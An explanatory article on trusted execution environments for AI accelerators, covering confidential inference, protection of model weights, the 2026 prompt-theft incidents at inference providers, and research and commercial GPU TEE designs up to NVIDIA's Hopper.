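# Trusted Execution Environments for AI Accelerators

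## What a trusted execution environment is, and why AI companies want one

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer. The machine's operator cannot read the code and data inside it, or change them without being detected, and the TEE can prove to an outsider what it is running. Processing data inside a TEE is called confidential computing. Intel and AMD have built TEEs into their processors for about a decade. Large AI models do most of their work on separate chips called accelerators, which got TEEs much later. The first commercial accelerator TEE came with NVIDIA's Hopper generation of graphics processors (GPUs), announced in 2022.

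### The path of one request

Suppose a lawyer pastes a client's contract into a chat assistant and asks for a summary. The lawyer's laptop encrypts the text with TLS, the protocol that also secures online shopping, so an eavesdropper on the network can't read it. The provider's front-end server then decrypts the request because it has to check the account, apply rate limits and choose a machine for the job. From then on, every machine that processes the contract has it in readable form. Many requests also pass through a reseller or an aggregator (a company that offers many providers' models through one interface), which typically decrypts the text and encrypts it again before sending it on.

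The request then reaches the host, the server that holds the accelerators. The host is mostly an ordinary computer, with a CPU, an operating system and usually a hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The CPU converts the text into tokens, numbers that stand for fragments of words, and sends them to the accelerator over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices. The accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models, such as a GPU or Google's TPU. Its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked in the same package as the chip, holds the contract's tokens, the answer as it grows, and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for each conversation so that the model doesn't have to recompute them.

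The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, are usually stored encrypted on disk. When the service starts, the host decrypts them and copies them into HBM, where they stay unencrypted for as long as the service runs, which may be weeks. A model too large for one accelerator is split across several, which exchange intermediate results over a faster connection, NVLink on NVIDIA's machines.

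The operator, meaning whoever runs the host (typically a cloud company), can therefore read the data in many places with ordinary tools. Hypervisors copy a virtual machine's memory whenever they take a snapshot, debuggers can do the same for a single program, and anyone who steals an administrator's credentials can do both. The data is unencrypted because the computation requires it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, starts from the premise that the arithmetic needs direct access to the inputs and the weights and produces unencrypted outputs.

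### What makes a TEE

A TEE combines isolation, protected memory and attestation. Isolation means that the hardware prevents all outside software from accessing the protected area, including the hypervisor and the operating system's kernel, which can read anything on a normal machine. Isolation must also block indirect access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that breakpoints, traces and counters stay off inside a TEE, since someone who can pause a program and inspect it doesn't need to read its memory directly.

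Protected memory secures data stored outside the processor chip. A server's memory modules are separate parts, so someone with physical access can tap the wires or remove a module. The processor therefore encrypts data before sending it to memory, using a key that never leaves the chip. Some designs also detect when someone alters the stored data or replaces it with an old copy, while others offer weaker protection against such tampering.

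Attestation is a signed report of which hardware and software are running, and its signature traces back to a key inside the chip. The report identifies the software by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the program does. The user, or a server that guards a decryption key, checks the report before sending anything secret. Without this check, isolation and encrypted memory would do little for a user who doesn't already trust the operator, because the operator could run an ordinary machine and claim it was protected. All later checks depend on the signing key and the boot code around it, which together are called the root of trust. Anyone who extracts the key can forge reports.

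A TEE doesn't stop the operator from switching the machine off. The hardware shields a program from its surroundings but doesn't restrict what the program does, so attested code can still write every prompt to a log. The protection against outside access isn't absolute either. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body whose definitions Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, aims only to make reading a TEE from outside economically or logically unviable as an attack while the program runs, and how much an attacker will spend depends on what the TEE contains.

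Several older protections sound similar to a trusted execution environment but leave gaps. Encryption in storage and in transit does not protect data while the processor is using it. Secure boot makes a machine check the signature on each piece of software before starting it. This keeps unapproved software from loading, but it hides nothing from an administrator of the approved software, and on its own it gives a remote user no evidence of what the machine is running. An ordinary virtual machine separates cloud customers from one another, but the hypervisor can still access all of their data.

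Homomorphic encryption is a more radical alternative that would remove the need to trust the chip at all, because it allows arithmetic on data that stays encrypted. In Paillier's scheme, multiplying the encrypted forms of two numbers *a* and *b* gives an encrypted form of *a* + *b*, so a server can add up figures that it cannot read. A language model also needs vast numbers of multiplications and some non-linear functions, and the schemes that can handle both are enormously slower than plain arithmetic. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that the technique was not yet mature enough for AI inference at the required scale and speed. The data therefore still has to be decrypted somewhere, and a TEE is an attempt to control where that happens.

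### TEEs on CPUs

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which appeared in 2015, protect part of a single program. The programmer moves the sensitive code into an enclave, a region of memory that the processor encrypts and that other software can enter only through fixed entry points. The operating system still schedules the program and moves its memory around, but it cannot read what is in the enclave. The advantage is a small trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. But programmers had to split their applications in two, and the first generation reserved at most 128 megabytes of protected memory for all enclaves on a machine. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each needs about a thousand times that much.

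Later designs protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. AMD's SEV-SNP reached server chips in 2021 and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) in 2023. The processor encrypts the memory of each confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor still allocates processor time and memory, but it cannot read the data in that memory. AMD's processors check a table that records the owner of every page of memory, which prevents the hypervisor from writing to a protected page or swapping it for another undetected. Intel places a small module of Intel-signed software between the hypervisor and the virtual machine, and the hypervisor must go through that module for any operation involving protected memory.

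Existing software runs in a confidential virtual machine almost unchanged, which is probably why the approach is popular with cloud companies. But the trusted computing base includes an entire guest operating system, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic count as extra attack surface that a leaner TEE would avoid. In Amazon's Nitro system, Amazon's own hardware and hypervisor provide the isolation. Outsiders can't easily verify such a design, though the security firm NCC Group has reviewed it. Researchers have found ways to bypass the protections of SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX, some of which require physical access to the machine.

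These CPU protections don't extend to the accelerator. The CPU encrypts its own memory but not the accelerator's HBM, so a confidential virtual machine that uses an accelerator without a TEE must hand over the prompt and the weights unencrypted. Building the same protections into an accelerator is hard partly because of how much data it moves. NVIDIA's H100, the first Hopper chip, has 80 gigabytes of HBM in its standard form and reads it at more than three terabytes a second. Its PCIe connection carries about a fiftieth of that, 64 gigabytes a second in each direction, and NVLink carries 450. Encryption on any of these paths has to keep pace, or an expensive chip sits idle. The protection also has to cover many chips and the connections between them, because the largest models don't fit on one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at between hundreds of billions and a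 few trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights need thirteen H100s, not counting the memory needed for conversations.

### Who hides what from whom

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe inference as involving three parties who need not trust one another. The user supplies the prompt and wants to hide both the prompt and the answer from the model owner and the operator. The model owner, usually the organisation that trained the model, wants to hide the weights and the architecture (the order and layout of the mathematical operations) from the user and the operator. The operator wants to host the service while assuring the other two that it cannot see their secrets. This benefits the operator because a cloud that cannot read its customers' data can sell to hospitals and banks that would otherwise not use it, and an intruder would find less to steal.

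In practice the roles overlap. An AI company that serves its own model from its own data centre is both model owner and operator. A bank that fine-tunes somebody else's model on its own records may become a model owner, since the new weights carry traces of those records. Where the weights are public, only the user has anything to keep secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore treat confidential data and confidential models as separate aims, each with its own design, and a system may provide only one of them.

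The program inside the TEE has to decrypt everyone's secrets, so parties who distrust each other have to worry about who builds it. If the model owner builds it, the user can't rule out a hidden function that copies prompts, and if the operator builds it, the model owner has the same worry about the weights. The paper proposes a generic program that contains no secrets of its own. Its source code would be open to all the parties who rely on it, with some way to confirm that the running version matches the source.

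### Private prompts

The case for private prompts rested mostly on what an operator or intruder could do until November 2026, when there was evidence of what some of them actually do. Moore (2026), of the industrial security company Dragos, reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* on about two million prompts that the company had sent to AI services. As traps, the prompts contained unique web links and working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Dragos planted each link or key in only one place, so any use of it meant that someone had read that prompt.

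Attackers had been copying requests inside three providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest, the thief took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October and tried some of the keys in them within hours. The thief also took requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests the copying happened at the front end, where traffic first arrives. Some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention flag, which commits the provider to not storing prompts, but Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

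Other leaks happened without a break-in. Sellers on a marketplace for cheap inference turned on logging and collected the requests they received. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, fetched the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those flagged to prohibit collection or retention. Responding to a report by the aggregator OpenRouter, the model developer MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from forwarded requests, including flagged ones, and visited some of them. The news site anoni.net recounts this in *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). It also reports Dragos's finding that requests sent through aggregators often pass through several relays, each of which can see the whole prompt and reply.

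OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company dropped three providers and withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. It is unclear how many real customers had data stolen. Dragos considers it almost certain that the thieves also copied genuine requests, because its bait prompts travelled alongside them, but it could observe only the bait.

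A TEE would have helped against some of this under certain conditions. If users had encrypted their prompts to a key that only an attested TEE held, the thief at the front end would have copied only unreadable data. But a TEE behind a front end that decrypts everything would not have protected the prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise count user data as confidential only if it is decrypted inside the TEE. Attestation works against the logging sellers only if the user's software refuses to send anything to a machine that cannot prove it runs a program that doesn't log.

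Phala, one of the providers involved in the affair, sells only TEE-based inference. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) argues that the TEE should have stopped the theft there, had Phala used it properly. The breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. In the same month, an attacker ran malicious code at NEAR AI, another seller of private inference, by exploiting a flaw in the model-serving software inside the TEE. These failures had more to do with deployment than with hardware, but that difference matters little to a user whose prompt has leaked. Demand is still growing, and Miller notes that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. Private inference has a drawback for model owners, who need another way to detect misuse if they can't read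 prompts.

### Theft-resistant weights

A leaked prompt harms the people it concerns, but a thief who copies the weights has the entire model and can run it on other hardware and train its safeguards away. The owner cannot revoke the copy. A trillion weights at one byte each fit on a single disk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also mention commercial motives: protecting the weights would let a model owner place its model with a cloud company, at small sites close to users for speed, or on a customer's own premises.

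The most demanding requirements come from RAND, a US research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) defines five security levels, starting with SL1, which should stop amateurs. SL4 and SL5 are for models with dangerous capabilities and concern state-backed attackers. SL4 should withstand most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, and SL5 most of the top-priority operations by the most capable states. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the RAND report strongly recommends confidential computing at both levels, when it is available, under certain conditions. The TEE must include protection against physical attack, and the key that encrypts the weights must originate in the TEE and stay there. The code inside must be fixed in advance, audited and signed, and may use the weights directly only as far as the workload requires.

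The most convenient way to manage the key that decrypts a model's weights is to have a key server in the cloud release it to any TEE that presents the right attestation. But the rule for releasing the key is a policy setting, which an administrator can change. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account at Amazon's cloud, finds the encrypted weights in storage and the matching key in the key server, edits the policy to grant access, and decrypts the weights. This attack succeeds even if every TEE works as intended. Keeping the key inside the TEE at all times prevents this attack, but the key must then be stored somewhere that survives a restart, and some current designs based on virtual machines have no persistent storage for it. One workaround is a key service that never shuts down and holds its keys in encrypted memory, but this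 creates other engineering problems.

RAND's list includes physical protection because the attackers include states, which can recruit a technician or take over a building. Makers of commercial TEEs have tended not to promise protection against the more determined kinds of physical attack.

A TEE also protects only the copy of the weights inside it. Other copies exist during training, in checkpoints and in backups. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to inference and warn that insecure backups may defeat it. For models at SL4 and above, they raise the more drastic option of keeping the weights confidential from the start of pretraining, so that even the model owner cannot access them directly. One way to do this is to train the model inside a TEE, which requires far more accelerators than answering a single query. Even encrypted weights are worth stealing, because a thief can store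 them until the key leaks or the encryption is broken.

### Governance

Attestation could also help people outside the three parties. If a chip can sign a statement of which program it ran, a regulator or a foreign government could check a developer's claim that a training run stayed below an agreed size, without seeing the weights or the data. This is harder to secure than private inference because the party under inspection may own the chips, keep them in its own building and have years to tamper with them. It could also do the forbidden work on other chips for which nobody has requested attestation.

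## What a mature design would have to show

The claim that no mature accelerator TEE exists simplifies several more careful statements, most of them from 2024. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a survey of research questions published in July 2024, describes TEEs as widely adopted on CPUs but little used so far on accelerators. Its main example is NVIDIA's H100. According to the survey, it was unclear whether a TEE could reliably prove a specific chip's identity or what data the chip was processing, and most implementations could not protect a job spread over several accelerators. It was also unknown how secure these systems were in practice, because independent testing was lacking, but the survey doesn't report any successful attack on an accelerator TEE.

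The main text of RAND (2024), a report on model weights, describes confidential computing for protecting weights as "still nascent and not production-ready" in mid-2024. An appendix says only that it "may not be" production-ready, and adds that the GPU versions had no protection against physical attacks. But the experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that it was the strategic next step, and RAND thought a correct implementation was feasible in the near term. The report's lead author, Sella Nevo, said in a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the hardware was "not really ready for prime time" but was close.

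Dan Lahav and Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, don't seem to have withdrawn this verdict. Lahav runs Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which still described confidential computing as a "promising technology" that could form part of a system for securing weights when it announced its 2025 paper with Anthropic. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national programme to reach RAND's top security level, with hardware security first on the list of needs.

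The most detailed recent version of the claim is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a March draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies. The draft states that "gaps remain relative to SL5 requirements". On Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the CPU. Commercial designs leave physical attacks out of scope. They also have no mechanism to stop an attacker from combining several authorised operations into one that leaks data. RAND's complaint in 2024 was that the technology wasn't ready for production, while the draft's narrower complaint is that it isn't enough against the most capable states.

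Some of the older doubts about accelerator TEEs are out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rates the technology as still requiring research and development before regulators could rely on it, mainly because of the outdated claim that it can't cover several GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the NVLink traffic between its GPUs.

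### The case for calling it mature

NVIDIA released its confidential computing mode in 2023, and the H100 version reached general availability in June 2024, around the time RAND was calling the technology not production-ready. NVIDIA now describes Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, as the technology's third generation. A Rubin rack forms a single protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA promises up to 98% of the performance of an unprotected system and says customers can move a model into the TEE without changing its code. It also says its GPUs will help expand Private Cloud Compute, the service Apple uses to run AI requests too demanding for its phones.

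Researchers without a product to sell have also praised NVIDIA's system. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a large group of mostly academic cryptographers and blockchain researchers, calls it "the most mature TEE platform targeting AI applications". The survey lists five providers that sell inference on such systems in production, including Tinfoil, Venice and NEAR AI. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on hiding memory accesses while text is turned into tokens, says that Meta, Microsoft and Google are building production services on NVIDIA's GPU TEEs.

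So RAND's description "not production-ready" no longer holds. But a product is in production once a vendor supports it and customers rely on it, which can happen well before anyone knows how well it resists a serious attacker. Phala and NEAR AI were both selling TEE-based inference when attackers got into their systems in 2026. "Most mature" also only ranks the technology against a few competitors, and Allen and colleagues follow the phrase with a long list of limitations. NVIDIA warns that its technology "does not certify a workload by itself".

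Adoption is also less advanced than the announcements suggest. VentureBeat reported on a December 2025 survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC, in which 75% of organisations said they were adopting confidential computing, but only 18% had it in production and the other 57% were running pilots. Those figures cover confidential computing in general, most of which doesn't involve accelerators.

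Production use provides some evidence. It reveals the protection's overhead and ordinary bugs, and it gives outside researchers a deployed system to attack.

### Six tests

None of these sources defines maturity, but the weaknesses they criticize and the strengths they claim suggest a definition. A mature accelerator TEE would cover a whole large model, have a threat model that matches its use, be open to outside inspection, tie its attestation to the actual machine, run with tolerable overhead, and have withstood independent attacks. How much each of these matters depends on what the TEE protects, which can range from a lawyer's prompt to model weights that a foreign intelligence service wants.

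A mature design would have to show that it protects the whole model, including the links between chips. When a model is split over many chips, one unprotected link can expose users' data even if every chip is secure. This matters less for private prompts, because a user can often choose a model that fits on one accelerator. The owner of a frontier model doesn't have that option, and training takes hundreds or thousands of accelerators. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise says that TEE-based control is viable now for smaller and distilled models, but that frontier-scale systems need more work on the GPU side.

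**A matching threat model.** A threat model lists the attackers a design is meant to stop. Commercial TEEs leave the physical security of the machine to the operator. Allen and colleagues point out that this makes confidential cloud services a joint product, in which the customer trusts the chip maker for isolation and the cloud company for physical security. This seems reasonable for a prompt sent to a large cloud, since the likely threats are intruders and nosy administrators. It is less reasonable at a cheap inference marketplace, where the seller has physical access to the server and may be the attacker.

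It fails outright for weights at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues assume an adversary comparable to a thousand people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art and a budget of up to a billion dollars. So they ask for tamper protection around the compute cores and memory, where data is unencrypted during computation.

**Inspection by outsiders.** Users of a TEE trust its manufacturer instead of the operator, but they have few ways to check whether the manufacturer deserves that trust. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) notes that the security of TEEs is hard to analyse and prove rigorously, unlike that of purely cryptographic methods. It also warns against the usual shortcut of comparing designs by the size of their trusted computing base, because the smaller base may contain the worse flaw.

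NVIDIA's design is particularly hard to study. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) contrasts customers, who switch protection on with a single command, with researchers, who face proprietary components and undocumented functions. At SL4, RAND wants all hardware to pass a source-code audit, and it named GPUs and network cards as an especially large gap.

The worst case is a manufacturer that cooperates with a spy agency. Allen and colleagues explain that nothing in the attestation protocol would stop the two from issuing valid reports for a fake TEE. They might not be able to read a TEE that was already running, but they could add their own machine to a network, perhaps without anyone noticing. Most people who send prompts can live with that risk because they already trust the makers of their phones and laptops. A government that relies on a foreign company's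 chips to verify a treaty probably can't. An AI company falls in between. It may be able to negotiate access to designs that the public never sees, so "outsiders" here need not mean everyone, but they must be independent of the vendor.

A mature design would have to tie each attestation report to a specific machine. A report might establish only that some genuine chip of the right type signed it. If users accept any genuine chip, an attacker who extracts a key from one in a laboratory can use it to pass off an unprotected machine anywhere in the world as genuine. The report also has to cover the CPU and the accelerator together, or a protected GPU could be paired with a host that reads everything passing through it. Physical security also depends on identifying the machine, because a guarded building doesn't help users who can't tell whether the machine is inside it. Allen and colleagues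 cite recent work that links a confidential virtual machine's attestation to evidence that its host is a specific, registered machine in a secured data centre.

This is the one test that arguably matters more for prompts than for weights. Someone using a chat assistant has no evidence about the server except what comes over the network. An AI company running its own data centre can send an employee to inspect the rack, though it will still want attestation in case the employee or the supplier is untrustworthy.

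**Tolerable overhead.** Operators leave protections with high overhead switched off or reserve them for a few customers. TEEs have far less overhead than the cryptographic alternatives. Allen and colleagues give a figure of under 7% for inference on an NVIDIA GPU with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, and close to zero for a 70-billion-weight one. The best system they cite for secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute on data that none of them can see in full, needs about five minutes to produce one token from a 7-billion-weight model.

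NVIDIA also reports minimal overhead in steady operation on its newer Blackwell Ultra machines, with a model of 397 billion weights. These figures are for inference. Training moves more data, and Allen and colleagues say its overhead can be substantial and treat it as an open research problem. Sellers of private inference compete on price, so even a modest overhead hurts them. A company guarding a model that could automate AI research, the main use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind for SL5, should be willing to accept much more overhead.

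**Surviving independent attack.** In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nevo said that there is no good way to establish from first principles that a system is secure, and that the field advances mainly by finding and fixing vulnerabilities. A lack of known attacks is therefore evidence of security only if capable people have looked for them. In 2024 hardly anyone outside NVIDIA had tried to attack the H100, so the absence of published attacks meant very little. Nevo also wants testers to have enough talent, time and money to resemble the attacker. Where they can't match a state's resources, they should get a head start, such as stolen credentials or inside knowledge of the design. Published academic attacks are probably a fair approximation of the threat to private prompts, but they show only the minimum that an attacker can do to steal weights that states want.

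### Are CPU TEEs mature?

CPU TEEs are hard to fit into any definition of maturity because they are widely used but have been repeatedly broken. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, credits Intel's SGX with "a mature body of applied work", including protected databases and tools for running unmodified programs. Trusted computing helps build nearly half the blocks on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, according to Allen and colleagues, so people with money at stake rely on it every day.

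The same survey by Allen and colleagues describes two different failures. The ÆPIC Leak came from a mistake in Intel's microcode, the low-level instructions built into the processor. When software read certain undefined addresses belonging to the interrupt controller, the processor returned leftover data because it had not cleared an internal register. An attacker without physical access to the machine, the kind SGX was supposed to stop, could use this to extract secrets from running programs and forge attestations.

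TEE.Fail requires a device on the memory connection and exploits a deliberate choice by Intel. The original SGX encrypted memory in a way that also detected tampering. To protect terabytes of server memory, Intel and AMD moved to a simpler scheme in which the same data stored in the same place always encrypts to the same result, so someone watching the connection can learn from the repetitions. Intel documents this trade-off and excludes physical attacks of this kind from its threat model.

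The ÆPIC Leak counts against SGX, but not decisively, because the manufacturer can correct such a mistake with an update, and attestation lets a remote user refuse machines that haven't installed it. A technology that researchers have attacked for a decade, and whose makers have an established process for repairing it, is more mature than one that nobody has examined. TEE.Fail is more serious for anyone worried about physical attacks, since fixing it would require a different memory design, but it changes little for customers who trust the cloud company's physical security.

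CPU TEEs are mature as a defence against a cloud's own software and remote intruders, if someone keeps them patched. They aren't mature against an attacker who can open the server, and long deployment doesn't change that. Wang and Oswald judged that CPU defences were more mature and GPU security was still evolving. Accelerators also inherit the CPU's problems. Most GPU TEEs rely on a CPU TEE to protect the driver, the host software that controls the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the CPU TEE may not need to attack the GPU.

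## Isolating a workload inside the accelerator

On an ordinary server, the GPU's driver controls almost everything on the chip. A library called the runtime turns an application's requests into commands, which the driver submits over PCIe. The driver also allocates the GPU's memory and writes the page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations. The GPU relies on these tables to keep programs apart. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) describes how an attacker who controls the driver can add a page of a victim's memory to a malicious program's page table, which lets that program read the page.

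The operator can also attack the GPU more directly. Memory-mapped I/O makes the GPU's control registers and memory appear to the host as ranges of ordinary addresses, so privileged software can read them. That software can also edit the command queue to choose which program the GPU runs and with what inputs. An early design called PixelVault kept encryption keys on a GPU, on the theory that its physical separation from the CPU would protect them. Other researchers then showed that an attacker could attach a debugger to the running program and read the GPU's registers. They also found that PixelVault was vulnerable because the GPU didn't clear memory before reallocating it.

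CPU makers dealt with similar problems by adding checks to the processor's memory system, but this is hard to copy on a GPU. Volos and his co-authors warn that GPUs are very sensitive to delays in address translation, so checks like those in SGX would leave much of the chip idle. GPUs also often lack the built-in privilege levels that separate an operating system from applications on a CPU, according to Wang and Oswald. Nor can the cloud company be locked out completely, because the host must keep enough control to administer the GPU, as Microsoft wrote in 2022. Microsoft also wanted protection that wouldn't slow the GPU much, raise its power budget or require major changes to its internal design.

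### Graviton and HIX

Graviton moves control of the page tables from the driver to the command processor, the unit on the GPU that receives commands and passes them on. The driver still chooses where in memory each piece of data should go, but it must request each page-table entry from the command processor. The command processor records the owner of each four-kilobyte page in a table and rejects any request that would give one customer's page to another. It releases an individual page only if the owner has authorised this with a secret key. The driver can still shut down a whole program without authorisation, for example after a crash, but the command processor then erases the program's pages before anyone else can use them. The ownership table takes up about 12 megabytes on a GPU with 6 gigabytes of memory, or 0.2%.

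The design divides the GPU's memory into three regions. The host can read the unprotected region, which holds data such as synchronisation signals, but not the protected region, which holds the customer's code and data and the page tables. Only the command processor can read the hidden region, which holds the ownership table and the keys. Volos and his co-authors assumed that an attacker could not tap the memory inside the GPU's package, so they left it unencrypted. This let them leave the cores and the memory controller unchanged.

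The researchers could not build the design because the command processors in commercial GPUs aren't programmable. Instead, their software translated each new command into existing ones that interrupted the host, where a program did the command processor's work. On an NVIDIA Titan Black card, they reported slowdowns of 17 to 33% for two machine-learning programs and one that prices stock options. The 17% figure, for a small image classifier, assumes that the command processor has a hardware decryption engine. With decryption in software, training the same classifier was 53% slower.

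Graviton did not address side channels, which leak information through timing or access patterns. *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues) criticised proposals for GPU TEEs in general for this omission. Graviton also covered only one GPU at a time, and the driver could no longer defragment memory because it couldn't move pages it didn't control.

*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang et al., 2019) proposes HIX, a design that leaves the GPU unchanged and modifies the CPU and its connection to the GPU. HIX moves the essential parts of the GPU driver out of the operating system and into an SGX enclave. The modified CPU lets only this enclave use the addresses that map to the GPU's registers and memory. An attacker who controls the operating system could still try to redirect traffic by changing the PCIe routing, so HIX freezes the routing when the enclave starts, and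 the hardware that connects the CPU to PCIe discards later changes. If an attacker kills the enclave, the GPU stays locked until the machine restarts, which clears the GPU's memory.

The HIX prototype also emulated its new hardware, using a virtual machine connected to a real GPU. The GPU was a GTX 580, an old card with only 1.5 gigabytes of memory, chosen because an open-source driver supported it. Nine benchmark programs ran 26.8% slower on average. One that moved a lot of data and did little arithmetic took about two and a half times as long, while multiplying two large matrices took only 6% longer. Serving a language model is probably closer to the matrix multiplication, because the weights cross PCIe once and then stay in the GPU's memory.

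HIX has weaknesses because it leaves the GPU unmodified. It doesn't protect against someone who uses special equipment to inject packets into the PCIe connection. The GPU has no built-in key to prove its identity, so HIX relies on the host's PCIe hardware to confirm that a real GPU is attached. HIX also doesn't support direct traffic between GPUs, which large models need.

### What outsiders could build

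Both teams used emulation because only manufacturers could supply the hardware their designs needed. Graviton required a different GPU, and HIX required a different CPU and PCIe controller. GPUs are especially hard for outsiders to change, a difficulty that Gu and colleagues call one of the greatest challenges in designing GPU TEEs. A GPU's internal processors run the vendor's firmware, and on current NVIDIA GPUs they reject anything that NVIDIA hasn't signed. Much of the surrounding software is also closed, so academic prototypes ran on old cards with open-source drivers.

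Emulation is a reasonable way to estimate speed. Graviton probably overestimates how long its new commands would take, because each emulated operation had to cross PCIe several times, while a real command processor would work directly on the GPU's memory. Researchers learn much less about security from emulation. They can argue that a set of rules would stop an attack if the hardware enforced them, but they can't find the mistakes in a chip that hasn't been built.

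Some researchers therefore looked for protections that would work on existing chips. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) used only software and ran on an NVIDIA A100, the data-centre GPU that preceded the H100. An SGX enclave on the host checks that a small piece of trusted code is running unmodified on the GPU, then uses that code to start the customer's program. Software checks of this kind usually depend on timing. The enclave sends a random challenge, and the GPU must compute a checksum of its own code so quickly that an attacker has no time to fake the answer.

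SAGE doesn't need a secret key inside the GPU. Ivanov and colleagues considered this an advantage because attackers have extracted such keys from other hardware. They also proposed SAGE as a second layer of defence in case a hardware TEE has a flaw. But in their comparison of designs, Wang and Oswald mark SAGE as needing additional support to manage the GPU's resources securely, the problem Graviton's ownership table was meant to solve.

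*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) prevents attacks by inspecting programs before they run. Its validator reads the compiled GPU code and works out which addresses each memory instruction can reach. If it can't prove that an instruction stays within its permitted region, the program needs an extra check while it runs. Well-optimised GPU programs tend to access memory in regular patterns, which reduces the need for these checks. Neither the image-recognition model nor the language model BERT needed any extra checks to answer queries.

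Honeycomb also has two small monitoring programs. One runs inside the application's confidential virtual machine and ensures that the GPU runs only validated code. The other runs beneath the GPU's driver and prevents it from giving one private page to two applications. Users therefore don't have to trust the driver or the compiler, each of which has about two million lines of code for the AMD RX6900XT card in the prototype. Mai and colleagues report that the trusted computing base is one-eighteenth the size of a Linux-based system's, and the language models they tested ran only about 2% slower.

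Honeycomb isn't a complete TEE for a remote customer. It assumes a secure path between the CPU and the GPU's registers, which other technology must provide. It also assumes that users know how the server is wired, including which PCIe slot holds the GPU, and a remote customer can't easily check that.

*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes a hardware design that was implemented in a real chip. The Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU) is an AI accelerator made by the British company Graphcore. It contains experimental security features, and a separate chip on the same board, the Confidential Compute Unit, serves as the root of trust. Once an application is running in the TEE, the host can no longer tamper with its state or with the IPU's configuration. The prototype was a development board with two GC200 IPUs.

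Volos and Vaswani, who had only been able to emulate Graviton, also worked on the Graphcore project. Gu and colleagues say that researchers can generally customise hardware more freely on accelerators other than GPUs. But a development board with experimental features is far from a product that customers can rent, and most AI companies were buying NVIDIA's chips.

By 2022, Microsoft had listed what a GPU would need, including a mode that isolates all sensitive state from the host, an on-chip root of trust that can sign attestation reports, and a driver that checks those reports and encrypts its traffic with the GPU. The list also included encrypted traffic between GPUs and a secure way to attach a GPU to a CPU TEE. Most of this required the manufacturer's cooperation.

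### NVIDIA's Hopper design

NVIDIA started from a feature it had built to stop people copying films. Its GPUs could set aside an area of memory for decrypted video frames. Any unit that read from this area could then write only to that area, except for a secured display unit that sent the picture to the screen. NVIDIA adapted the idea for the A100 under the name Ampere Protected Memory, and Microsoft offered it to selected cloud customers. It kept their data secret but not their code, and it could not guarantee that either was free of tampering. Hopper was the first generation to protect the secrecy and integrity of both code and data.

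Graviton treats the driver as a potential attacker, because it belongs to the operator and serves several customers. With Hopper, NVIDIA instead gives the whole GPU to one confidential virtual machine and runs the driver inside it. The driver can then manage memory as usual, without a table of page owners, and the GPU only has to keep the host out. However, the driver and the virtual machine's operating system become part of the trusted computing base.

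To turn protection on, the operator changes a setting stored on the card and resets the GPU, which clears its memory. The GPU then starts several small security processors in sequence. The first is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), whose initial code is fixed in the chip. On some boards, an external security chip also checks the FSP's firmware. The FSP verifies NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which initialises the chip and manages its resources. The GSP then starts a third processor, SEC2.

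SEC2 appears to handle most of the tasks specific to confidential computing. It sets up the protected memory, produces the attestation report and erases memory after a program finishes with it. Gu and colleagues had to infer much of this from patents and from the messages between the driver and the chip, because NVIDIA has published little about these processors. In a 2023 talk, NVIDIA said that the FSP sets up the protected mode and handles attestation, but its patents assign both jobs to SEC2. Gu and colleagues don't think this discrepancy affects security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip.

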